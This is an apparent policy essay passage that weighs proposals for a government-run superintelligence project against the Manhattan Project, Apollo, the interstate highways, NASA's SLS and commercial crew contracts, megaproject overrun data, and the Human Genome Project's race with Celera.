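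One plant at Oak Ridge used giant magnets to bend the two kinds of uranium onto slightly different paths. Another pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. A third, added in 1944, separated the two kinds with heat. Each plant worked too slowly on its own, so in 1945 the operators fed the partly enriched uranium from one into the next to make the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The reactors at Hanford made the plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb.

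Having alternatives also saved the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, measurements of reactor-made plutonium showed that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory dropped the design that summer and moved much of its staff to implosion, which a small group had been working on since 1943. In an implosion bomb, explosives crush a ball of plutonium.

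Groves also began building before the scientists had finished their research. Work on the gas plant started in 1943, when nobody had a barrier good enough for it. That same year, the chemical company DuPont began building reactors at Hanford that would each produce 250 million watts, although Fermi's pile in Chicago had produced half a watt on its first run.

The first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944 but shut down within about a day because a by-product called xenon-135 was absorbing the neutrons. DuPont's cautious engineers had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Filling these channels gave the reactor enough fuel to overcome the xenon, so DuPont avoided a long rebuild.

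Within days of taking over the project, Groves obtained the right to use the top wartime priority rating, AAA, which put its orders for scarce materials ahead of other military orders. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver to wire the magnets at Oak Ridge. Groves had authority over construction, research and security, with only a small committee above him. He approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site two days after getting the job.

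The Manhattan Project also relied on companies that already knew how to design a huge factory, hire tens of thousands of people and keep the machinery running. DuPont worked at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, and Chrysler made equipment for the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont's contract covered its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it worked quickly because of the war. A federal AI project in peacetime would need to give its contractors another reason to hurry.

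Most of these methods spent extra money to save time. Building three kinds of uranium plant is wasteful if one would have been enough, and building early means tearing some of it out again. A federal AI project could also trade money for speed if Congress allowed it. But the American labs already try different approaches in parallel because they compete. Merging them into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects, would remove that variety unless the new management funded several approaches, and a manager with a single budget is under pressure to cut what looks like duplication.

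### How far the government ran it

The Manhattan Project was a government project by the definition used here, but private employers did much of the work. The University of California managed Los Alamos under contract, making it an early contractor-operated laboratory, and an industrial contractor ran Hanford under the same arrangement. Wellerstein describes the project as a collaboration between the military, civilian agencies, industrial contractors and academic scientists, all of whom were necessary.

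The project therefore offers little support for a state laboratory staffed by civil servants. It offers much more for the joint ventures and partnerships that Aschenbrenner, the Harrises and even Altman have in mind, provided that the state gives the orders. DuPont's engineers could argue for extra fuel channels, but DuPont couldn't have sold plutonium to another customer or decided when the bomb was ready.

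The Trump administration has likened the Genesis Mission, a federal program that would combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies, to the Manhattan Project. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post compares the two and argues that Washington was the sovereign owner in the 1940s but is "a mere tenant" today. That seems fair about where the computing power and expertise are now. It's less fair about what the government could do, since it also owned almost none of what it needed when it started the Manhattan Project in 1942.

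### Whom the secrecy kept out

Groves and his superiors withheld information about the project from Congress. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money came from the president's discretionary funds. When members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, asked about the project that was using so many resources, the War Department told them to stop. In February 1944 a few congressional leaders gave the department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", though they still knew almost nothing about the project.

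This helped the project move quickly. Nobody held hearings when the cost grew to five times the $400 million that Bush had guessed in December 1942. But it also left the most important decisions to a tiny group. Wellerstein writes that fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime atomic policy. The bomb was meant to deter Germany, but as the work advanced, the planners came to assume they would use it, and few of them questioned this. In 1945 scientists at the University of Chicago tried to start a discussion about whether to use the bomb, but the officials in charge never took their proposals seriously.

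The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for the argument that a government project would align superintelligence with democratic values. An elected president authorized the project, and another elected politician, Truman, decided to use the bomb, which he had learned about in detail only after becoming president. This was more democratic than leaving the decisions to a company's board, but only weakly democratic. If a federal AI project copied the secrecy to move faster, the public would have very little say in the values of the system it built.

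Wellerstein concludes that the project's secrecy kept Congress and the public out of the discussion "but not Joseph Stalin". Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed information to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two, though nobody can know.

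Aschenbrenner may be right that the government would guard model weights better than a startup would. But Los Alamos had several spies even though it was a fenced site in a remote desert and the Army censored the mail. A leak would probably also do more harm this time. Stalin's scientists had the design by mid-1945 and still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Anyone who stole the weights of a finished model would need only enough computers to run it.

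### A race against a program that had stalled

Fear of a German bomb drove the project from the beginning. Yet in June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved handing the project to the Army, the German leadership decided against an all-out effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working for him thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and labor elsewhere. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) concludes that the American sprint was never needed to deter Hitler and instead led to the bomb being developed sooner.

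The Allies learned only in November 1944 that the Germans were far from building a bomb, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. The following April the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in southwestern Germany. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction.

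The project changed very little as the German threat faded. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because that threat was his only reason for being there, but almost everyone else stayed. The planners had already shifted their focus to Japan, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against it.

The Allies had good reason to start the Manhattan Project. In 1942 they had no good way to find out how far the German program had progressed, and the Germans had begun with a strong group of physicists. But the project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. By the end of 1944 it had 100,000 workers, nearly finished plants and a great deal of spending to justify. An American superintelligence program that began out of fear of China could be just as hard to stop if it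 turned out that Beijing mostly wanted AI in its factories.

### The monopoly that followed

Congress rejected the War Department's plan for peacetime, which would have kept atomic energy secretive and close to the military. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave control to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947. Under the act the government owned all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, unless the commission released it. The act also cut off cooperation with other countries, including Britain, which had contributed scientists and early calculations.

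The monopoly served the weapons program poorly at first. The wartime leaders had planned so little for peacetime that the expensive infrastructure deteriorated, and Wellerstein writes that the program languished until the late 1940s. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. After the Soviet test the government spent heavily, and by 1960 the stockpile had passed 18,000. The government could produce weapons on an enormous scale once it wanted to, though it still used private contractors to run the plants.

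Civilian power came more slowly. The law barred private companies from owning reactors for eight years, until Congress rewrote it in 1954. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957, and the Atomic Energy Commission owned its reactor. By then, state programs in the Soviet Union and Britain had already connected reactors to their grids, so state ownership can't fully explain the American delay. Cheap coal and the military's first claim on uranium were other likely reasons, though the ban on private ownership probably didn't help.

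Aschenbrenner gives a more optimistic account of this history. He writes that the government kept the weapons while civilian nuclear energy flourished in private hands in the 1960s and 1970s, and he expects superintelligence to follow the same path. But civilian nuclear energy took well over a decade after the bomb to flourish. Nobody lost a business during that time, because no nuclear power industry existed in 1946. AI companies, by contrast, already have customers, whose payments help fund the next generation of models.

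### How well the comparison fits AI

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have neglected the Manhattan Project framing in particular. She still thinks the nuclear comparison is useful when it draws attention to the danger of letting one person make such a consequential decision. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of the frontier labs alone can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes indirectly, though, when people misuse it after its release.

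Her comparison gives Aschenbrenner's proposal only limited support. He wants superintelligence under the chain of command that controls nuclear weapons, but Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over those weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit it. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to the president would add accountability but still leave the decision to one person.

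A bigger difference is that atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1942. Groves hired physicists from universities and borrowed engineers from companies that had no competing product. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that in AI, the main organizations, intellectual property and investment are all private. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings polar opposites because the government started and oversaw the whole atomic enterprise.

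Private ownership of the AI labs could make a federal project either faster or slower. Groves had to build a laboratory on a mesa and two industrial towns from almost nothing, while a government that took over the labs would inherit most of what it needed. But it would first have to buy, compel or outbid their owners. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas a government that took charge of AI and then decided to slow it might crash the market.

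The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal, and on 16 July 1945 everyone at the test site could see that the bomb worked. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. Superintelligence has no such clear endpoint, and no comparable test would settle whether a system had democratic values.

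Finally, the bomb had a single customer. The Congressional Research Service cites this and the project's clear goal as reasons the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to energy research. Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent $118 billion on energy technology, in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the bomb, but the results are generally considered less successful. Energy research had to satisfy several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell in a market the government didn't control. Today's AI has the same two problems.

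Aschenbrenner has a good reply to this last objection. He points out that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that Boeing developed bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. The government could similarly order one AI system for its own use and leave the commercial market to the companies. That would restore the single customer. It would also give the project a clearer goal, provided that officials could write down what they wanted. They could at least test a specification such as "defend these networks against any known attack", but "superintelligence aligned with democratic values" isn't a testable specification.

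The Manhattan Project's scientists may be a better analogy than its organization. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to study why scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons very similar to those AI developers give today, and he concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is possible. Joseph Rotblat is a counterexample because he left the project, but the work continued without him.

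## Apollo, the interstate highways and the Space Launch System

The other two projects on Altman's list, Apollo and the interstate highways, were public peacetime programs. Congress debated their budgets openly, reporters covered their failures, and people outside the federal government did most of the work. A federal AI project would probably face similar conditions, so these two programs are better evidence of how government ordinarily performs than the Manhattan Project is. Apollo met its deadline, while the highways missed theirs by more than twenty years.

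### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The United States had by then put one man in space, for fifteen minutes. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, eight years and two months after the speech. NASA had a small head start because it had considered a lunar landing as early as 1959 and engineers were already working on the rocket's main engine.

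Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, reconstructed Apollo's cost from NASA's old budget documents. The program cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to the society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The largest cloud companies planned to spend roughly that much on infrastructure in 2025 alone. As a share of the economy, Apollo was a bigger effort, equivalent to about $641 billion in 2019, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. Even that comes to only about $50 billion a year, so a federal AI project on the scale of Apollo wouldn't outspend the private sector.

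Dreier (2026) reports in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money. He writes that the country funded it "like a race it had to win". In 1966 all of NASA received about 4.4% of federal spending, compared with about 1% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. Dreier argues that the early surge let engineers tackle the hard problems before they could delay everything else. His employer lobbies for space budgets, but Groves had also used money to save time on the Manhattan Project.

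NASA's staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, but contractors employed about ten times as many people on its work. About nine-tenths of the agency's budget went to outside organizations, mostly companies. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and Grumman built the lunar lander. NASA kept enough engineers to check the contractors' work. Its Marshall center in Alabama built the earliest of the rocket's first stages before Boeing took over. That experience must have made it harder for a supplier to mislead officials about the work.

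NASA also took risks to save time. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran its human spaceflight office, dropped the plan to test the Saturn V's stages one at a time and decided to fly all three together on the first launch. In August 1968, with the lunar lander running late, managers decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon without one, and it launched four months later.

Some of the haste was dangerous. On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the inner hatch opened inward, so the pressure inside held it shut. NASA and North American gave the capsule a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. Both organizations replaced senior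 managers. Congress then learned that General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, had sharply criticized North American's work in 1965, and that NASA's leaders hadn't passed on his findings.

NASA didn't fly a crew until October 1968, 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire, but it still met Kennedy's deadline. This was possible partly because the rocket and the lander weren't ready either, and engineers worked on them during the delay. This gives some support to the view that a national AI program could stop for safety reasons without failing. But NASA stopped because three astronauts had died and the danger was obvious, while people might not notice a dangerous flaw in an AI system until after they had deployed it.

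Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing and kept falling afterwards. NASA canceled the last three planned landings and wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that "FY 1974 funding is not required". These cuts were reasonable for a project with a clear finish. A superintelligence would need monitoring and repair for as long as anyone used it, so funding that ended with the first success would not cover much of the important work.

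### The interstate highways

In 1956 Congress authorized $25 billion for fiscal years 1957 through 1969 to build a 41,000-mile interstate highway network, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Construction was not largely complete until 1993 (Brooks and Liscow, 2019). The last gap in I-95, near Philadelphia, closed in 2018.

The cost of the interstates also rose, from the $27 billion over ten years that everyone used in the debates of 1955 and 1956 to a final estimate of $128.9 billion in 1991. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire gave the Federal Highway Administration his "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending and blamed mismanagement. The agency's *The Golden Fleece* instead attributes the increase to more than 2,000 miles of urban routes left out of the $27 billion figure, mileage that Congress added later, stricter standards, and expensive city land.

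The Federal Highway Administration isn't a neutral source on its own cost overrun, but its records are detailed. Its *Part III* (1998) attributes 52.2% of the itemized increase to changes in unit prices, which include inflation. Land accounts for 10.2% and changes in roadway design for 8.5%.

Even after adjusting for inflation, spending per new mile of interstate more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s, according to Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow's *Infrastructure Costs* (2023). The prices of labor and materials explained little of the increase, while rising incomes and house prices statistically explained about half. Brooks and Liscow also found suggestive evidence that costs rose because citizens gained more of a voice in government decisions. From the late 1960s, residents could use environmental reviews and lawsuits to make planners reroute a road, add noise barriers or cancel the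 project.

Some of the delay therefore came from democracy, since people whose homes lay in a highway's path had gained a way to object. Altman's first two premises conflict here, because asking the public what it wants takes time, whether a government or a company does it.

The highways are otherwise a weak precedent for a federal AI project. They required no new inventions, and drivers could use each stretch as soon as it opened, so finishing late did less harm than it would in a race. The program also doesn't quite fit the definition of a government project used here. The federal government paid 90% of the cost and enforced common standards, but the states built the roads and still own them, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*.

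### Two ways of buying spacecraft

Since 2006, NASA has bought spacecraft under two very different kinds of contract, so the two can be compared within a single agency. NASA used one kind for the Space Launch System (SLS), a giant rocket, and Orion, the crew capsule it carries toward the Moon. It used the other for privately designed vehicles that take cargo and astronauts to the International Space Station.

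In 2010 Congress told NASA to build SLS and Orion by reusing contracts and hardware from the space shuttle and from Constellation, a Moon program the Obama administration had just canceled. Critics called the rocket the "Senate Launch System", because the law protected existing suppliers and their jobs. NASA then awarded the main development contracts without competition, on cost-plus terms. Congress wanted the first launch by 2016, as SpaceRef recounts, but SLS didn't fly until November 2022.

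*NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, puts the cost of each of the first four launches at $4.1 billion. That includes $2.2 billion for the rocket, about $1 billion for Orion, $300 million for a service module supplied by Europe and $568 million for ground systems. These figures exclude development costs. A later audit raised the total to at least $4.2 billion per launch, according to Gizmodo. Paul Martin, then inspector general, told Congress in 2022 that the costs were unsustainable.

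NASA ran up about $6 billion in cost increases and more than six years of delays on the rocket's boosters and engines, according to an audit quoted by David, even though using old hardware was supposed to save money. The engines come from the shuttle program, which reused them, but SLS drops four into the ocean on every flight. A new one costs around $100 million.

NASA first used the second approach for cargo. In 2006 it agreed to pay two companies fixed sums for reaching milestones, such as a design review or a test flight, and the companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves. One was SpaceX, which received a total of $396 million. It reported spending about $300 million to develop its Falcon 9 rocket, whereas NASA used its cost models to estimate $1.7 billion to $4 billion, depending on the assumptions. The other company, Rocketplane Kistler, couldn't raise its share. NASA dropped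 it in 2007, having paid only for the milestones it had reached, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX and Orbital Sciences both went on to deliver cargo.

NASA again used fixed-price contracts to carry crews. In 2014 it awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to build and fly capsules that it hoped to certify by 2017. SpaceX was certified in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions to the International Space Station by the end of September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Boeing's capsule, Starliner, still had no certification.

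| Vehicle | Main contract type | Planned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS and Orion | Cost-plus | First flight by the end of 2016 | First flight in November 2022, first crew in April 2026 |
| SpaceX cargo Dragon | Fixed milestone payments | Delivery test in 2009 | Reached the station in May 2012 |
| SpaceX Crew Dragon | Fixed-price | Certification by 2017 | Certified in 2020 |
| Boeing Starliner | Fixed-price | Certification by 2017 | Uncertified in September 2026 |
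| SpaceX Starship lunar lander | Fixed-price | Ready in 2024 | In development, landing planned for 2028 |

Every vehicle in the table was late, so fixed prices don't guarantee speed. SLS slipped by almost six years and SpaceX's two Dragons by about three. The difference in cost is larger, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Dragons fly to the space station, about 250 miles up, while SLS is meant for trips to the Moon, a thousand times farther away. SpaceX's lunar lander is closer to SLS in difficulty, and it is years late under a fixed-price contract.

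### Why the contract changed behavior

Suppose a supplier expects a job to cost $100 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a $10 million fee, the government pays $110 million if the estimate is right and $160 million if the cost rises to $150 million. The supplier earns $10 million either way. Under a fixed price of $110 million, the supplier would lose $40 million if the job cost $150 million and earn $30 million if it cost $80 million.

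Cost-plus contracts often include an award fee, which officials can reduce if the work is poor. On SLS they rarely did. Boeing received 86% of the available fees on its first core-stage contract, with a rating of "very good", while the stage was three years late and billions of dollars over budget. NASA's inspector general also found that contractors had started work before agreeing on terms. NASA and Boeing took two years to settle the price of the core-stage contract, and by then NASA had spent too much to bargain well. NASA couldn't easily switch manufacturers, because a new one for the core and upper stages would have needed about $4.5 billion for its own factories and processes.

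Fixed prices also change how the customer behaves. Officials can keep revising the design under a cost-plus contract because the contractor gets paid for every revision. With a fixed price, each change means a new negotiation, so NASA had good reason to specify what a capsule had to do and leave most of the design to the company. SpaceX made many of its own parts and learned to land and reuse its boosters. Because it could also sell Falcon 9 launches to satellite operators, its incentive to cut costs extended well beyond the NASA contract.

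NASA has considered buying SLS as a service too, from a joint venture of Boeing and Northrop Grumman. It hoped to halve the price of each rocket, which the inspector general projected at $2.5 billion, according to Exterra JSC's *OIG Recommends Transition of SLS Production to Commercial Service Contract*. George Scott, then acting inspector general, testified that the savings were unlikely, partly because the plan assumed that customers other than NASA would want to use SLS. Without such customers or a competing supplier, a new contract would have made very little difference.

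Projects can succeed under cost-plus contracts. Most of Apollo's big contracts were cost-plus, as was DuPont's contract at Hanford. Apollo's suppliers had a public deadline, and NASA had the money and the engineers to press them to meet it. Cost-plus terms may even have helped, since no sensible company would have quoted a fixed price for a Moon landing in 1961.

A federal AI project would face a similar problem. Officials who want to direct the research closely, and change direction as they learn, will probably have to pay whatever the work costs. If they want a firm price, they have to describe the result in advance and let the company decide how to reach it. By the definition used here, commercial crew was only partly a government project, because NASA set the goal and the safety requirements but didn't run the engineering. It is better evidence for the partnership Altman wants than for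 purely private development, since SpaceX depended heavily on NASA's money in its early years. The federal government later used purchase commitments for Covid vaccines to similar effect.

### Starliner

Boeing had the same customer as SpaceX, the same type of contract and $1.6 billion more to spend. It had decades of experience in human spaceflight, and many people considered it the safe choice. On Starliner's first test flight, in December 2019, the clock was wrong by about eleven hours, and the capsule never reached the space station. The second uncrewed flight succeeded in 2022. In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the station but leaked helium and lost several thrusters on the way. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX Dragon the following March, after nine months instead of about a week.

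Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner. The fixed price protected taxpayers from most of that loss, although NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287 million to avoid a possible gap in flights. The fixed price didn't make the capsule work, however. A contract can give a company a reason to finish quickly and cheaply, but the company still needs the right people and enough testing, and it may cut tests under the pressure. Boeing also had no other customers for Starliner, so every further improvement added to a loss it had little hope of recovering.

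NASA could still send astronauts to the station because it had paid for two capsules. It tried the same approach with spacesuits in 2022, when it hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to compete. Collins withdrew in 2024 because it couldn't meet the schedule, which left NASA with one supplier. If the government merged the AI labs, it would start with only one supplier. A fixed-price contract would then give it very little protection, because it would have no alternative if that supplier failed or wanted more money.

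### Artemis in late 2026

Artemis, the program to return Americans to the Moon, uses both kinds of contract. In April 2026, on Artemis II, SLS and Orion carried astronauts around the Moon for the first time. SLS has been slow and expensive to build, but it has flown successfully on both of its missions. It therefore supports only one of the two claims in Altman's third premise, the one about speed.

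In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, 2026). In October NASA (2026) confirmed that it planned the test for 2027 and the landing, on Artemis IV, for 2028. Outside experts doubt the 2028 date, and China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026). The plans for both SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers required transferring super-cold propellant between spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had done as of May 2026.

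The new plan also made a lot of hardware useless. NASA OIG found that NASA had halted or repurposed four Artemis systems that were up to seven years late. Their combined contract value had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. One was an upper stage for SLS that Boeing had agreed to deliver in March 2021 for $962 million. When NASA stopped the work in 2026, the contract had grown to almost $2 billion and the first flight unit still wasn't ready, according to Spider's Web's *Powrót na Księżyc miał być wielki. Został rachunek na 5,9 mld dol* (2026). NASA also removed $1.6 billion of work on a launch tower from its assets, according to Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026).

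Besides contracts, funding and staffing help explain these results. According to Dreier, Artemis has received about $6 billion a year on average since 2017, and the amount has stayed much the same whatever problems the program faced. He expects it to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo. About one in five NASA employees left in 2025, leaving roughly 14,000. Artemis has not had the early surge of money and staff that Apollo had. It is therefore a poor guide to what the government could do if Congress treated superintelligence as an emergency, though it may be a good guide to what would happen if Congress announced a race and then funded it like any other program.

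NASA announced in October that its engineers had redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part themselves in five months, for about a tenth of the cost an outside vendor had earlier estimated. This is one part, and the agency chose to publicize it, but it suggests that civil servants can work quickly when they have the skills and the authority, contrary to the usual view that private suppliers are faster.

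### The projects people forget

Altman named three of the most famous projects in American history. Anyone who judges governments by such a list will be too optimistic, because successful projects become famous and most failures don't. A fairer method is to count how many projects went to plan in a large group that includes the ones nobody remembers.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from dams and railways to software. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that a little under half came in on budget. Only 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. Information technology projects cost 73% more than planned on average, largely because about 18% of them overran by at least half. Those projects averaged 447% over budget. Solar farms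 overran by only 1%, which Flyvbjerg attributes to building the same small unit many times. Data centers might share some of that advantage, but the research needed for superintelligence probably wouldn't.

Critics such as Peter Love, an Australian engineering professor, object that the size of an overrun depends on which early estimate a researcher treats as the budget. The interstates support this objection. They cost nearly five times the $27 billion estimate used in the congressional debate, but only about three and a half times the first detailed estimate, which officials sent to Congress in 1958.

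Flyvbjerg also finds serious overruns among the private projects in his data. The Channel Tunnel, which private investors financed, cost about 80% more than planned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers only public programs. In 2025 it reported that major weapons programs were expected to take almost twelve years from their start to deliver even an initial capability. Private companies build most of those weapons, so the delays can't be due only to civil servants. Twelve years would be far too slow for a race in which the lead is about seven months.

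These figures don't show whether a government would be slower than the labs, because an overrun measures a project only against its own plan, and the labs rarely publish schedules that outsiders could check. Comparisons with private industry also tend to leave out the companies that failed. People who cite SpaceX as proof that private industry is faster seldom mention Rocketplane Kistler, which went bankrupt. SpaceX's own first three rockets failed, and by Elon Musk's account a fourth failure in 2008 would have finished the company.

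A high failure rate matters more to a single national project than to a competitive industry. If five labs each had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 97%, compared with 50% for a single project. The labs use similar methods and the same chips, so their chances aren't independent and the true advantage is smaller.

The canceled Superconducting Super Collider is one project that never makes these lists. It was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a 54-mile ring under Texas, and a consortium of universities ran the laboratory under contract to the Department of Energy. In 1987 officials put the cost at $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had passed $11 billion, the Cold War was over, and Congress wanted to cut the deficit. It ended the project that October, after spending about $2 billion and digging nearly 15 miles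 of tunnel. Physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the collider's main targets, at CERN in Switzerland in 2012. In June 1993 the House of Representatives also voted on canceling the space station that SpaceX now supplies, and the station survived by one vote.

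## The Human Genome Project against Celera

The Department of Energy, whose Super Collider was canceled, also helped run the Human Genome Project, which finished early and under budget. The project set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical "letters". In 1998, about halfway through its planned schedule, a private company called Celera began competing with it, promising to finish sooner and for a tenth of the money. This is the closest precedent for a race between a government and a private lab toward the same technical goal.

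### A fifteen-year plan and a three-year plan

The department proposed the idea in 1986, while studying how radiation affects human biology. It formally launched the project in 1990 with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Congress heard that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) by NHGRI, the NIH institute that led the American side. This was only loosely a government project by the definition used here. Federal officials wrote the five-year plans, but laboratories in six countries did the sequencing, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, shared much of the cost.

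In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced the venture that became Celera. They said they would "substantially complete" the sequence in three years at one-tenth of the federal cost, or roughly $300 million. The public project had spent about $1.9 billion and was just starting to sequence human DNA in bulk. The House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998) records a hearing the next month at which the chairman asked whether bureaucracy was making the federal program slow and expensive or whether a thorough job took that long.

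### Reading a genome in pieces

The sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only about 550 letters at a time, so biologists used a "shotgun" method. They broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read the fragments, and had a computer join them where they overlapped. This works well for bacteria but is harder with human DNA, because about half of it consists of repeated sequences, and it is hard to determine which repeat a fragment came from.

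The public project dealt with the repeats by making a map first. Its laboratories cut the genome into overlapping chunks of about 170,000 letters and worked out where each chunk belonged on the chromosomes. They then broke each chunk into fragments and used a computer to reassemble it. A repeat could still cause errors within a chunk, but it couldn't cause a fragment to be placed on the wrong chromosome.

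Celera skipped the map and broke the whole genome into fragments at once. To get past the repeats, it read both ends of fragments whose approximate length it knew, such as 2,000 or 10,000 letters. Two reads from the ends of a 10,000-letter fragment had to lie about that far apart in the genome, so the computer could use the pair to bridge a repeat between them. Venter (2000) reminded Congress in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* that one witness at the 1998 hearing had predicted the method would fail "catastrophically". Working with a publicly funded team, Celera first tried the method on the fruit fly and published that genome in March 2000, but the fly was an easier test because its DNA contains far fewer repeats.

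Skipping the mapping stage can't account for much of the promised saving. Waterston, Lander and Sulston's *On the sequencing of the human genome* puts mapping and preparing DNA fragments at less than 10% of the total cost of sequencing. Most of Celera's speed had to come from its sequencing machines and computers. Perkin-Elmer's new machines needed much less manual work, and Celera's 300 produced 175,000 reads a day, according to Weitzman's *The Celera paper*. About 800 processors then assembled the reads.

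Perkin-Elmer also sold the machines to the public laboratories, so Celera couldn't keep that advantage to itself. The comparison of budgets wasn't quite fair, because the federal $3 billion also covered maps, new technology, work on five other organisms and research on ethics, and Celera could use many of the results for free.

### How the public side responded

The Wellcome Trust doubled its commitment within days of the announcement. Scientists on the public project insisted that they weren't in a race, but later in 1998 they moved their final deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001, as The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reported. They soon moved the draft's deadline forward too.

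Many observers credited Celera for the acceleration. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, since the machines were improving and the project had already revised its plan in 1993 after faster progress than expected. But the project cut two years from its schedule within months of gaining a competitor, so it probably hadn't been going as fast as it could. This is evidence that federal projects can speed up, but need someone to push them.

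The public project also sped up by deciding to publish a rough draft before the nearly perfect sequence it had been aiming for. Venter told Congress in April 2000 that the public data consisted of more than 500,000 unordered fragments, and that the project risked sacrificing quality for credit. He was a competitor, but his criticism of the quality was fair, since the public draft had about 150,000 gaps.

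On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced both teams' results at the White House, with Venter and Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, beside him. The public project had its working draft and Celera had what it called a first assembly. The teams had agreed to share the occasion after long talks about toning down their public quarrel. They published their papers in February 2001, one in *Nature* and the other in *Science*.

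Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome. The public laboratories continued until April 2003, reducing the gaps to fewer than 400 and the errors to less than one in 10,000 letters. NHGRI put the final cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, though it has said exact accounting was difficult with so many funders. This sequence covered only 92% of the genome, because no machine could yet read the most repetitive parts. Another consortium filled in the rest in 2022, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*.

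The two sides reached a draft at the same time, but only the public project went on to finish the sequence. Celera probably had little reason to continue, because closing the remaining gaps was slow work and its customers could expect to get the result free from the public project.

### How much of the work was Celera's

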